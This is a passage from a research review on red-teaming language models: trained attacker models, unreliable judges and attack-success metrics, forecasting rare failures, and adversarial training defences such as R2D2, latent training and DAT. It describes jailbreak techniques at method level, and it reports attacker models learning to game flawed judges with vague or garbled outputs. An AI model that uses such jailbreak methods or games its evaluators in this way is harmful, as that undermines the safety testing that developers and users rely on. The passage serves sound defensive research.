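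For some unseen goals, every attacker scored zero because the goal and the detector did not match. In one test, the detector looked for a web image whose address contained private data, but the attacker's instructions did not make clear that the output had to be an image, so a zero there does not measure the target's safety. The malware detector was too lenient because it counted any code it recognised. In an earlier experiment that used this detector as the reward, the attacker learned to make vague requests for a script for security purposes.

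Training also made successful attacks slightly less varied than those of the original Qwen3-8B. The researchers used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several outputs for the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), GRPO can narrow a model's outputs to one high-reward kind, even though it penalizes the model for moving away from its starting version. The supplied examples and disguises probably limited this narrowing, because the attacker tended to use them.

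Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for attacks that differed from a fixed set written by the original Qwen3-8B. With one combination of settings, this increased variety and success on unseen goals but slightly reduced success on the training goals. With the settings that had previously worked best, training failed and the attacker almost never succeeded. The researchers could not explain this failure and lacked the computing resources to investigate it.

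The reward design may explain this. An attack can differ from the fixed set without working, and the two rewards had equal weight, so the attacker may have learned to produce different attacks rather than effective ones. The fixed set also excludes the attacker's own later prompts, so an attacker that repeated one unusual prompt would keep receiving the full bonus. This could not happen with the growing record that Hong and colleagues used.

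### Weaker attackers and stronger targets

Developers would save money if they could test a large model with a smaller one, and they may have to use a weaker attacker when the target is the most capable model available. Several experiments suggest that small models can successfully attack larger ones. A 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher, given suitable examples, drew offensive replies from the 280-billion-parameter chatbot 13.4% of the time, slightly more often than human attackers. When Lee and colleagues trained an attacker against Llama-2-7B-Chat and sent its prompts to GPT-4o, 65% of them succeeded.

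Attackers trained against one model are not always as effective against a larger one. Ozcam and colleagues trained attackers against Gemma 3 4B and tested them on the 12B version. The English attacks remained about as effective, but the Turkish ones succeeded much less often, which the researchers attribute to the Turkish attacks being less varied.

A weak attacker is hard to train because reinforcement learning can only reinforce attacks that sometimes work. *No Offense Taken* (2023) repeats the DeepMind experiment on a small scale, with GPT-2 Large as the attacker. Reinforcement learning raised the rate at which the attacker drew offensive replies from 42% to 69% for one starting model, but only from 3.7% to 4.2% for a weaker one.

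A weak attacker may succeed so rarely against a strong target that it has almost nothing to learn from, and its low success rate would then look like evidence that the target is safe. One way around this is to start with an easier target. Lee and colleagues trained an attacker against Gemma-2B, saved its attacks, tested them on other models and retrained the attacker on those that worked. The retrained attacker was considerably more effective than the original.

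These experiments pair particular attackers with particular targets and use different goals and judges, so they cannot show how quickly attack success declines as the gap in ability grows. Measuring that would require testing attackers of many strengths against the same set of targets. The targets were also much less capable than the leading models of 2026.

### Different wording, same weakness

A set of attacks can look varied and still expose only one weakness. Counting shared phrases detects repeated wording, and embeddings detect similar meanings, but neither shows why an attack worked. For example, one disguise applied to 50 topics produces 50 attacks with different meanings. Beutel and colleagues came closer to measuring tactics by excluding the topic, though two attacks in different styles may still rely on the same weakness. They also noticed that the attacks produced with novelty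 bonuses looked fairly uniform to a human reader, despite scoring higher on variety.

The target's replies can help distinguish different kinds of failure. Perez and colleagues found that the DeepMind chatbot sometimes recited discriminatory jokes from its training data and sometimes insulted the user. Removing the jokes from the data might fix the first problem, but there is no reason to expect it to stop the insults.

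A more direct test is to train the target against one set of attacks and see which others stop working. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma-2B to refuse the prompts from each of six methods, then tried every method's prompts on every copy. The copy trained on prompts from the two-stage GFlowNet method resisted the other reinforcement-learning attackers best, while none of the other copies could resist that method's prompts. This suggests that the GFlowNet method found weaknesses the others missed. However, a copy that was more likely to refuse any prompt would also have done well, and the researchers' tests of general ability did not measure over-refusal.

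## How failures are judged and counted

A judge has to decide which outputs are failures before developers can count the failures or train on them. The judge's mistakes distort an attack's reported success rate and change what an attacker model and its target learn. The success rate also depends on the number of attempts, so two percentages that look comparable often measure different things.

### Programs that look for refusals

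The simplest judge is a program that searches each answer for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. But an answer can avoid refusing and still not help the attacker. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into four low-resource languages, as Yong and colleagues had done, and sent them to three small open models. The keyword program counted 96.0% of the cases as successes, while a language model that graded the content of the answers counted 2.7%. The researchers read one model's 50 answers and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English.

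Such a program can also overlook refusals. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent the same 250 prompts to seven open models. Their list of refusal phrases used only straight apostrophes, so the program missed refusals written with curly ones. At least 80 of the 472 apparent successes were refusals of this kind, 49 of them from Llama-3.1-8B.

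Niloy and Rahaman also had a language model, Phi-4-14B, read the first 500 characters of each answer and label it harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. The table shows the share of prompts that succeeded under each way of counting.

| Target model | Keyword program | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
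| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |

Llama-3.1-8B has the worst result in the first column and the best in the last. Without the 49 misread refusals, its figure in the first column would fall to about 21%.

The other two columns are also unreliable. Niloy and Rahaman had not validated Phi-4's labels against human ones, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than Phi-4 did. They had already seen the results when they decided to count partly harmful answers, and Phi-4 graded its own answers as well as the other models'. The study is good evidence that the choice of judge can change a ranking, but its weaknesses make it weak evidence for any particular ranking.

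### Rubrics and useless answers

A rubric is a set of written scoring instructions for a person or a model. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wrote one that measures how much an answer would help the attacker. A language model decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

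score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores zero, and so does a cheerful answer with no usable content.

To test the StrongREJECT rubric, researchers paid five people to rate 1,361 answers and took the median rating of each as correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search for refusal phrases overestimated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, and the judge used in PAIR by 0.15. OpenAI's moderation filter underestimated it by 0.16. StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier both had average errors of about 0.01.

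The overestimate arises partly because many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce Yong and colleagues' Scots Gaelic results on GPT-4, the answers were generally vacuous or incoherent. They then tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, an open model trained to comply with any request. Dolphin would have answered without a jailbreak, so a lower score had to come from reduced ability. The jailbreaks that were best at getting safety-trained models to comply tended to lower Dolphin's scores the most. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

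PAIR and a persuasion-based method, both of which produce ordinary prose, were exceptions and still drew useful answers. A more capable model may also lose less of its capability when reading a coded or translated request, so an attack's low score on a 2024 model may not hold for that model's successors.

### People and models as judges

Researchers usually treat human ratings as the standard, but human raters also need a definition of failure. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) told its labellers to count an answer as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Souly and colleagues were interested in usefulness, so the two studies could judge the same faulty answer differently. Human rating is also expensive. Souly and colleagues spent their whole labelling budget of $2,500 on those 1,361 answers. At that price, labelling 10,000 attempts at a single request would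 cost about $18,000.

Most researchers use a language model as the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four such judges with human labels on answers that several attacks drew from four open models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than random guessing. For one judge on one target model, the chance that a harmful answer scored higher than a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

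The audit included only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The result therefore shows that the other judges could hardly separate real failures from false ones among suspicious answers, not that judges are wrong about half of all outputs. By the paper's counts, people found 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers (22%) harmful. The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but its remark that higher harm ratings were rarer agrees with the counts.

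An answer's wording can also sway a judge. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) asked 11 models to judge which of two answers was safer, and found that apologetic phrasing alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Larger models were not consistently harder to sway. Combining the verdicts of several models reduced the effect but did not remove it. Agreement among judges is also weak evidence that they are right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which its judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

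### How a judge's errors enter training

A trained attacker learns to produce whatever the judge flags. Let α be the true success rate of an attack strategy, TPR the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. If every flagged answer earns one point, the expected reward is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose one attack strategy elicits a real failure 10% of the time, and the judge flags 90% of real failures and 5% of safe answers. The strategy's expected reward is 0.135. Another strategy never elicits a real failure but produces garbled answers, and the judge flags 40% of them. Its expected reward is 0.40, so training favours it. This probably happened in Hong and colleagues' experiment, where the attacker found silly replies that the classifier labelled toxic.

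Searches without a trained attacker can also exploit the judge's errors, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* calls judge hacking. The study included a version of GCG that uses the judge's verdicts to help choose tokens. Across the attacks studied, human ratings of harmfulness did not consistently rise as the search progressed.

False failures then enter the target's training data. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the judge flags 18 of these and 5% of the other 980 answers. Of the 67 flagged answers, 49 (73%) are safe. If the developer trains the target to refuse all 67 prompts, most of that training is misdirected, because the target had already refused or given an acceptable answer, and some of it could increase over-refusal. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies of defences rarely measure over-refusal consistently, so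 this damage could easily go unnoticed.

When the judge misses a failure, the attacker gets no reward for it and so isn't trained to find more like it, and the target never trains on it. If the same judge also rewards the target, the target could learn a style that the judge tends to pass, such as opening with an apology, without becoming any safer.

### Three kinds of attack success rate

The attack success rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeed. The rate within k attempts is the share of requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The rate for the best of several attacks is the share of requests for which at least one attack in a collection succeeds.

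If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 2%, the probability of at least one success in k = 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. This is higher than 2% because the attacker has more chances, even though the model is equally vulnerable on every attempt.

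The formula applies to one request with a fixed p, so using it with an average over many requests can give the wrong result. An average of 2% could mean that every request works 2% of the time, in which case about 87% of requests would succeed at least once in 100 attempts. It could also mean that 2% of requests always work and the rest never do, in which case the rate stays at 2% however many times the attacker tries.

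Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, saw a milder form of this in two Llama 2 models when they varied the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. The success rate per attempt stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 attempts rose steadily with randomness. More randomness made many requests less likely to work on any one attempt, while giving a small chance of success to others that had almost never worked.

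The best of several attacks matters to a developer because a real attacker can try them all. Souly and colleagues found that the most effective single jailbreak on GPT-4o had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.74. When they counted only the most effective jailbreak for each request, the average was 0.95.

Judging errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, and its errors are independent, a model that never fails will appear to fail on 63% of requests within 100 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each. The keyword program found at least one success for every request, while the StrongREJECT rubric found one for half of them. One of the researchers read the answers informally and found one for about 42%. The model had refused every request when asked once, so repeated attempts did reveal a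 real weakness, but the keyword program made it look more than twice as large as the informal reading did.

Best-of-N is especially vulnerable to the judge's false positives because it makes so many attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also found harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The correction is rough because a request with several flagged answers is more likely to have at least one real failure. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. Hughes and colleagues' manual review should have removed many of these errors from their Best-of-N figures.

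### Why two rates may not be comparable

Comparisons of success rates can mislead when attacks get different numbers of attempts. In a comparison published by its developers, the jailbreak Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Generation Exploitation sampled 392 answers to each request and succeeded if the highest-scoring one passed the judge, while GCG had a single answer. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts.

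Simple repetition can rival elaborate attacks. Sending each of 160 requests to Llama 2-7B 50 times, with highly random sampling and no jailbreak, succeeded on 83% of the requests. An earlier study, which used a different judge, reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model and requests.

Changing the number of answers allowed per request can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which hides a request in nested layers of fiction, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer per request, and rewriting succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both were limited to five answers per request, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The lower limit also reduced the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole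 drop.

Studies also differ in the goals they test. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests, all meant to break AI companies' rules, and found one that asked how creators of adult content manage their online presence. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activity, so a high success rate on such a list is weak evidence about a model's safety.

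A judge may distort the comparison between two models even when it is equally accurate on both. Suppose two models each fail on half of all attacks. For model A, the judge flags 76% of failures and 16% of safe answers. For model B, it flags 90% and 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, but the measured attack success rates are 46% for A and 60% for B. Beyer and colleagues applied two widely used judges to more than five million answers and found that the success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models.

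Small details of the set-up also affect the measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack on one Llama model with several reasonable choices of prompt format, token filter and numerical precision, and the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Many test sets are also small. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%, so a ten-point difference between two such results could be chance.

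### Failures too rare to see in a test

Suppose a model fails once in a million uses. The chance that a test of 10,000 prompts finds even one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

The test would almost certainly find nothing, yet the developer should expect about 100 failures in 100 million uses.

A set of tests with no failures puts an upper limit on the true failure rate. If that rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 independent tests would be (1 − p)^10,000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the 95% upper confidence bound is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce about 30,000 failures. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

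The bound assumes that the judge detects every failure and that the test prompts resemble those in actual use. If the judge misses half the failures, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000. Testing with ten thousand plain English questions gives no bound on how often a model fails in Zulu, or when a user is searching for failures. Redwood's measure, the time a skilled attacker needs to find a failure, addresses the last case more directly.

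### Forecasting the tail

A developer can learn more from each test prompt by estimating how likely it is to cause a failure, even if no failure occurs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define the elicitation probability of a query as the chance p that one randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They estimate it by sampling many answers or, when the behaviour is a specific answer, by calculating the model's probability of giving that answer.

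Their method converts each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. For many kinds of distribution, the theory of extreme values predicts that the highest score among n queries grows roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

highest score among n queries ≈ c + d × log n

The researchers fit c and d to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

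Suppose, for illustration, that the elicitation probability is 10^−4 for the riskiest of 100 queries and 10^−3 for the riskiest of 1,000. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The straight line implies that it will shrink by a quarter again with every further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.25 for 10,000 and about 1.69 for 100,000. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is therefore 10^−1.69, or about 2%.

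A developer may also want the chance of at least one failure when every query gets one answer. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, this is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The probability of at least one failure across many queries can be large even when each query is unlikely to produce a failure on its own. If a model answers 100,000 queries, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the probability of at least one failure is 63%.

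Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using another model to write requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they forecast the riskiest of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. Across the sample sizes they tried, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores, not just the highest.

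The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, but a popular model may receive billions of queries a day. The forecasts also depend on a judge. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific answer or keyword, which only approximates the chance that the model gives useful help.

The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ. In the invented example, suppose one in 1,000 later queries uses a kind of rewording that was absent from the test and works half the time. Among 100,000 queries, about 100 would use it and about 50 would cause failures, although the forecast gave the riskiest single query only a 2% chance of causing one. A larger sample of the old queries would not correct this error. The estimate can also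 be too high, for example if the test consists of jailbreaks and most users ask ordinary questions. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast with data from real use, which would help with gradual changes but give less protection against an attacker who adapts.

### A fixed test of cyber misuse

Giving every model the same prompts, the same number of attempts and the same judge avoids many of these problems. Scale, a company that red-teams models for AI developers, did this in September 2026 with 1,849 human-written prompts. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results for six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability, such as reconnaissance and data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Each prompt was a single message with no follow-up.

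A language model judged an answer to be a violation if the answer was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The worst performer was an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, with violations on 44% of prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%, or fewer than 19 prompts.

With so many prompts, random variation cannot explain a gap of this size. A consistent bias in the judge could still affect the gap, and the 44% applies to only one open-weight model. The figures also measure only how the models responded to this list. An attacker who revised each prompt after a refusal might well succeed more often, even against the two best models.

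Scale's wider scoring system rates the request and the answer separately. Graders first rate the harmfulness of the request from the prompt alone, because a prompt can look more innocent or more malicious depending on how harmful the answer is. They then rate how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user given working code only has to find a target, but one given a general explanation also has to write the code.

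The severity of a failure depends on both ratings. In an example from Oathout and colleagues, a working vulnerability scanner is a medium-severity finding if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. If an attacker splits a job into harmless-looking pieces, graders score the whole conversation, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool are scored as a working tool.

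Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure under this system. Oathout and colleagues say that most people who ask for security help are developers, students and defenders, and that an attacker can turn to a more permissive model if one refuses. To check for over-refusal, they write four versions of a request on the same topic and test whether a model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

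## Training the model on worst-case inputs

A developer who has collected working attacks can fine-tune the model to refuse them. When Samvelyan and colleagues did this, the old prompts almost stopped working, but a new search still succeeded 39% of the time. Adversarial training in the stricter sense keeps searching while the model learns, so each update responds to attacks on the current weights. The versions researchers have tried on language models differ mainly in whether the search can change the words of a prompt, the numbers that represent those words, or the model's internal activity.

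### Two loops and two errors

Mądry and colleagues gave the problem its usual form in their work on images:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training input, y is the right output, θ is the model's weights, and δ is a change to x from an allowed set. The loss L is large when the model does badly. The inner loop holds the weights fixed and searches for the change that makes the loss largest. The outer loop then adjusts the weights to reduce the average of those worst losses. The search has to start again after each update, because the worst change for the old weights may have no effect on the model with the new ones.

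For jailbreaks, a training example usually consists of a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. The inner search looks for the change that makes the harmful answer most likely, and the outer loop trains the model to refuse despite it.

The average E can cover two different sets of inputs. Let ℓ(x, y) be the worst loss that any allowed change to x can cause. The empirical robust risk averages it over the n examples in the training set, and the population robust risk averages it over the whole distribution q that the model will meet:

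R_emp = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ)

R_pop = E_q[ℓ(x, y)]

Training can directly reduce only R_emp, but R_pop is the risk when users and attackers prompt the model. Hu and colleagues use this distinction to separate two errors. The search may fail to find the worst change near a training prompt, or the training set may lack whole kinds of prompt, such as questions in the past tense.

The two errors add up. If R_found is the average loss under the changes that the search did find, then

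R_pop − R_found = (R_emp − R_found) + (R_pop − R_emp)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that R_found is 0.2, R_emp is 0.5 and R_pop is 1.4. A perfect search would raise the developer's estimate from 0.2 to 0.5, but it would miss the remaining 0.9, which comes from prompts unlike any in the training set. Hu and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on the search and neglected these missing prompts.

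### Training on discrete attacks

GCG, the gradient-guided token search, is an obvious choice for the inner loop, but it takes about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters. *HarmBench* (2024) presents a faster method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2. It keeps a pool of 180 attacks and continues to improve them as the model changes, instead of starting each one from scratch.

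At each training step, the program draws eight attacks from the pool and refines each with five GCG iterations against the current model. It then updates the model to reduce the sum of three losses. The "away" loss is high when the model is likely to begin the harmful answer, and the "toward" loss is high when it is unlikely to give a fixed refusal. The third is an ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations, included to keep the model useful. After every 50 updates, the program resets a random 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

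The researchers trained a Mistral model in this way for 500 updates, which took 16 hours on eight data-centre graphics processors. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the trained model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. Every other attack in the study also worked less often than on Zephyr 7B, a similar model without the adversarial training. But the gains were smaller for PAIR, TAP and other attacks that don't resemble GCG's strings, and *HarmBench* concludes that training may need several different kinds of attack. The past-tense rewording later broke the R2D2 model on 98% of requests, which supports this conclusion.

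### Perturbing the input embeddings

R2D2 is slow mainly because its search has to choose among whole tokens. A token's embedding, however, can change by any amount. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) moved the inner search to the embeddings and called the method continuous adversarial training (CAT).

The search repeats a step much like the one in the panda attack:

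δ ← δ + α × sign(gradient of log p(harmful answer | x + δ))

Each step moves the embeddings of the prompt's tokens a little further in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely. The program takes ten steps and keeps each token's total change within a small limit, between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding in the models they trained. The weights are then updated to reduce

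−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary request)

The first term moves the model towards refusal, and the second moves it away from harmful responses. The second term could keep falling for ever, since a probability can always get closer to zero, so the researchers gave both terms almost no weight once they passed a cut-off. The third term prevents the model from learning to refuse everything.

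An attack in R2D2 takes 2,565 forward passes (runs of the model) and 5 backward passes (calculations of a gradient), while an attack in continuous training takes 10 of each. Xhonneux and colleagues report that continuous training needed at least 299 times less computation overall than R2D2. On one processor, a single update took 3.2 seconds with continuous training and 26 minutes with R2D2.

No user can type a perturbed embedding, because it generally matches no token in the vocabulary. The method is therefore useful only if resistance to perturbed embeddings carries over to attacks written in real text. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it often did. On Zephyr 7B, the PAIR attack succeeded 10% of the time after continuous training and 40% of the time after R2D2. Another model trained with the same data and a similar loss but no perturbations became no more robust, so the perturbations were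 responsible for the improvement. However, PAIR still succeeded often on two of the five models after continuous training, and the tests used only 40 requests.

They also found that a model's loss under embedding attacks predicted its loss under GCG, with a correlation of 0.99. The reported p-value implies that this correlation was calculated from only four models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proposes a theoretical explanation for the carry-over.

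A second version of the method, CAPO, needs no harmless conversations. It compares the trained model with the original one. Let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the refusal, minus the amount by which it has raised that of the harmful answer. The loss is

(h − 1/(2β))²

The loss is smallest when h reaches a fixed target, so moving the model further from its starting point does not reduce the loss. A small β sets a distant target, which made the models more robust but less useful.

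### Perturbing internal activations

An embedding is only the first of many internal representations. Each layer of the network turns its input into a new set of numbers, called activations, and later layers tend to represent more abstract features of the text. Latent adversarial training perturbs these activations. If f is the part of the network before the chosen layer and g the part after it, the objective becomes

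min_θ E[ max_δ L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) proposed latent adversarial training as a defence against failures that nobody has thought to look for. Many different prompts may lead to a harmful answer through similar activations, so a search over activations might reach a failure without finding any of the prompts that cause it. The search can also reach activations that no real prompt produces, and some of the training may therefore go into preventing failures that could never happen.

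Casper and colleagues used untargeted attacks, which made the right answer less likely without aiming at a particular harmful one. In one experiment, they used Redwood's injury data and tested the classifiers on attacks written by hand by Redwood's contractors. Perturbing activations improved the balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy by only about 1% more than perturbing embeddings did. The advantage was much larger for image classifiers. In those experiments, ordinary adversarial training often made the classifier more vulnerable to 18 other kinds of attack. Casper and colleagues found latent training less predictable than training on inputs, and sensitive to the choice of layer. They did not test jailbreaks.

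In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) made the attacks targeted and applied them to jailbreaks. The search perturbs activations at the prompt's positions to make a specific harmful answer likely. It does this at four layers spread through the network, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer. They combined this with embedding perturbations and a toward-and-away loss.

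On Llama-3 8B, the training reduced GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9%. The success rate of an attack that supplies the first words of a harmful answer fell from 48.8% to 6.8%, which suggests that the training affected more than the opening tokens. Refusal training with the same kind of loss but no perturbations had already lowered these rates to 3.9% and 13.5%, so the perturbations account for the smaller part of each drop. They helped most clearly against PAIR, whose success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3% under refusal training alone but fell to 3.3% with the perturbations. The experiment on this model doesn't separate the effect of perturbing activations from that of perturbing embeddings.

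The training used more than 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer hours of processor time. The practical saving is still large, but counting passes evidently overstates it. Other researchers have used latent training to remove backdoors.

### Redirecting representations and mixing attacks

Circuit breakers, another method from 2024, also act on activations but don't search for a worst case. Developers train the model to turn internal representations that would lead to a harmful answer into what Hu and colleagues describe as refusal states. The method is appealing because any jailbreak, however worded, must presumably produce such harmful representations to work. In Hu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3 8B, circuit breakers cut GCG's success rate from 39% to 3%, but Best-of-N still succeeded on 56% of requests. Attacks adapted to this defence have also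 weakened the case for it.

*MixAT* (2025) combines discrete and continuous attacks in training. The discrete attacks can reach prompts far from the original wording, and continuous perturbations then cover the area around those prompts. Because the perturbations take little compute, training takes about as long as it does with continuous attacks alone. When each request was tested with several attacks and counted as a failure if any of them succeeded, the MixAT models failed on fewer than 20% of requests, compared with more than 50% for earlier defences.

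A worst-case figure like this covers only the attacks tested. Hu and colleagues tested a MixAT version of Llama-3 8B and found that GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N each succeeded on at most 4% of requests, but a newer attack succeeded on 77%.

### Sampling prompts for a fixed answer

The newer attack used a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can easily continue a question with an answer but can't easily work backwards from an answer to a question. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so a user can supply the answer and have the model fill in the question. This technique is called inpainting.

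Suppose the fixed answer is "Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." The model might fill in "How do I hard-boil an egg?", "My yolks are always runny, what am I doing wrong?" or "How did my grandmother get her eggs so firm?" It doesn't need an instruction to try the past tense, because it produces questions that go naturally with the answer.

Hu and colleagues built Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) on this idea in February 2026. The outer part of the method supplies prompts that the training set lacks:

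1. Take a harmful answer for each of 100 behaviours from HarmBench's training set. Each answer starts by agreeing to help.
2. Have LLaDA, an open diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, write 1,000 prompts that fit each answer.
3. Send every prompt to the target model and score the reply with the StrongREJECT rubric.
4. Keep the 16 highest-scoring prompts for each behaviour, or 1,600 in total.

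The inner part is continuous adversarial training on those 1,600 prompts. A program perturbs their embeddings for 20 steps on Llama-3 8B and 40 on Qwen2.5-14B, and the developer trains the model with the toward-and-away loss. The researchers set no real limit on the size of the perturbation, so only the number of steps restrains the attack. The full objective is

E[ max_δ L_adv(x + δ, y) ] + λ × KL

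where E averages over the harmful answers y and the prompts x sampled for them. The KL term penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour on ordinary conversations.

### What the bound assumes

Hu and colleagues prove that reducing the risk on sampled prompts also limits the risk on real ones, provided the diffusion model imitates real prompts well. Let R_diff be the robust risk when the prompts come from the diffusion model. Then

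|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε

The loss must lie between −M and M. Each harmful answer has a true distribution of prompts that go with it, and the diffusion model approximates this distribution. The total variation distance between the true distribution and the model's version is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of prompts. The theorem assumes that this distance, averaged over harmful answers, is at most ε, which here stands for the diffusion model's assumed accuracy.

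The proof uses the fact that if two distributions are a distance t apart, one can be turned into the other by moving a share t of the probability. At worst, all of this share moves from prompts where the loss is −M to prompts where it is M, which changes the average loss by 2Mt. Averaging over the harmful answers gives the bound. With M = 5 and ε = 0.1, for instance, the two risks differ by at most 1. With ε = 1 the bound is 10, which is trivial because any two numbers between −5 and 5 differ by at most 10.

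Hu and colleagues do not measure ε, and doing so seems infeasible because the true distribution of prompts is unknown. The theorem also assumes that harmful answers are drawn from their true distribution, whereas the experiment used 100 behaviours from a benchmark. Keeping only 16 of every 1,000 prompts also changes the prompt distribution, so the model doesn't train on the one that the bound describes. The theorem gives a reason to expect better coverage to help, but it doesn't certify the trained model.

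### Results on Llama-3 8B

The table shows the share of 100 requests on which each attack succeeded after different kinds of training. The requests came from JailbreakBench, a different benchmark from the one used in training. "Any attack" means at least one attack succeeded, and asking for 1,000 answers to the unaltered request counts as an attack. The last column gives the score on XSTest, which measures how often a model complies with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

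| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous (CAT) | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
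| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Counting only the best attack on each request, attacks succeeded less than half as often against models trained with DAT as against those trained with MixAT, the next best method. The difference was larger on Qwen2.5-14B, where the attack success rate was 18% with DAT and 75% with MixAT.

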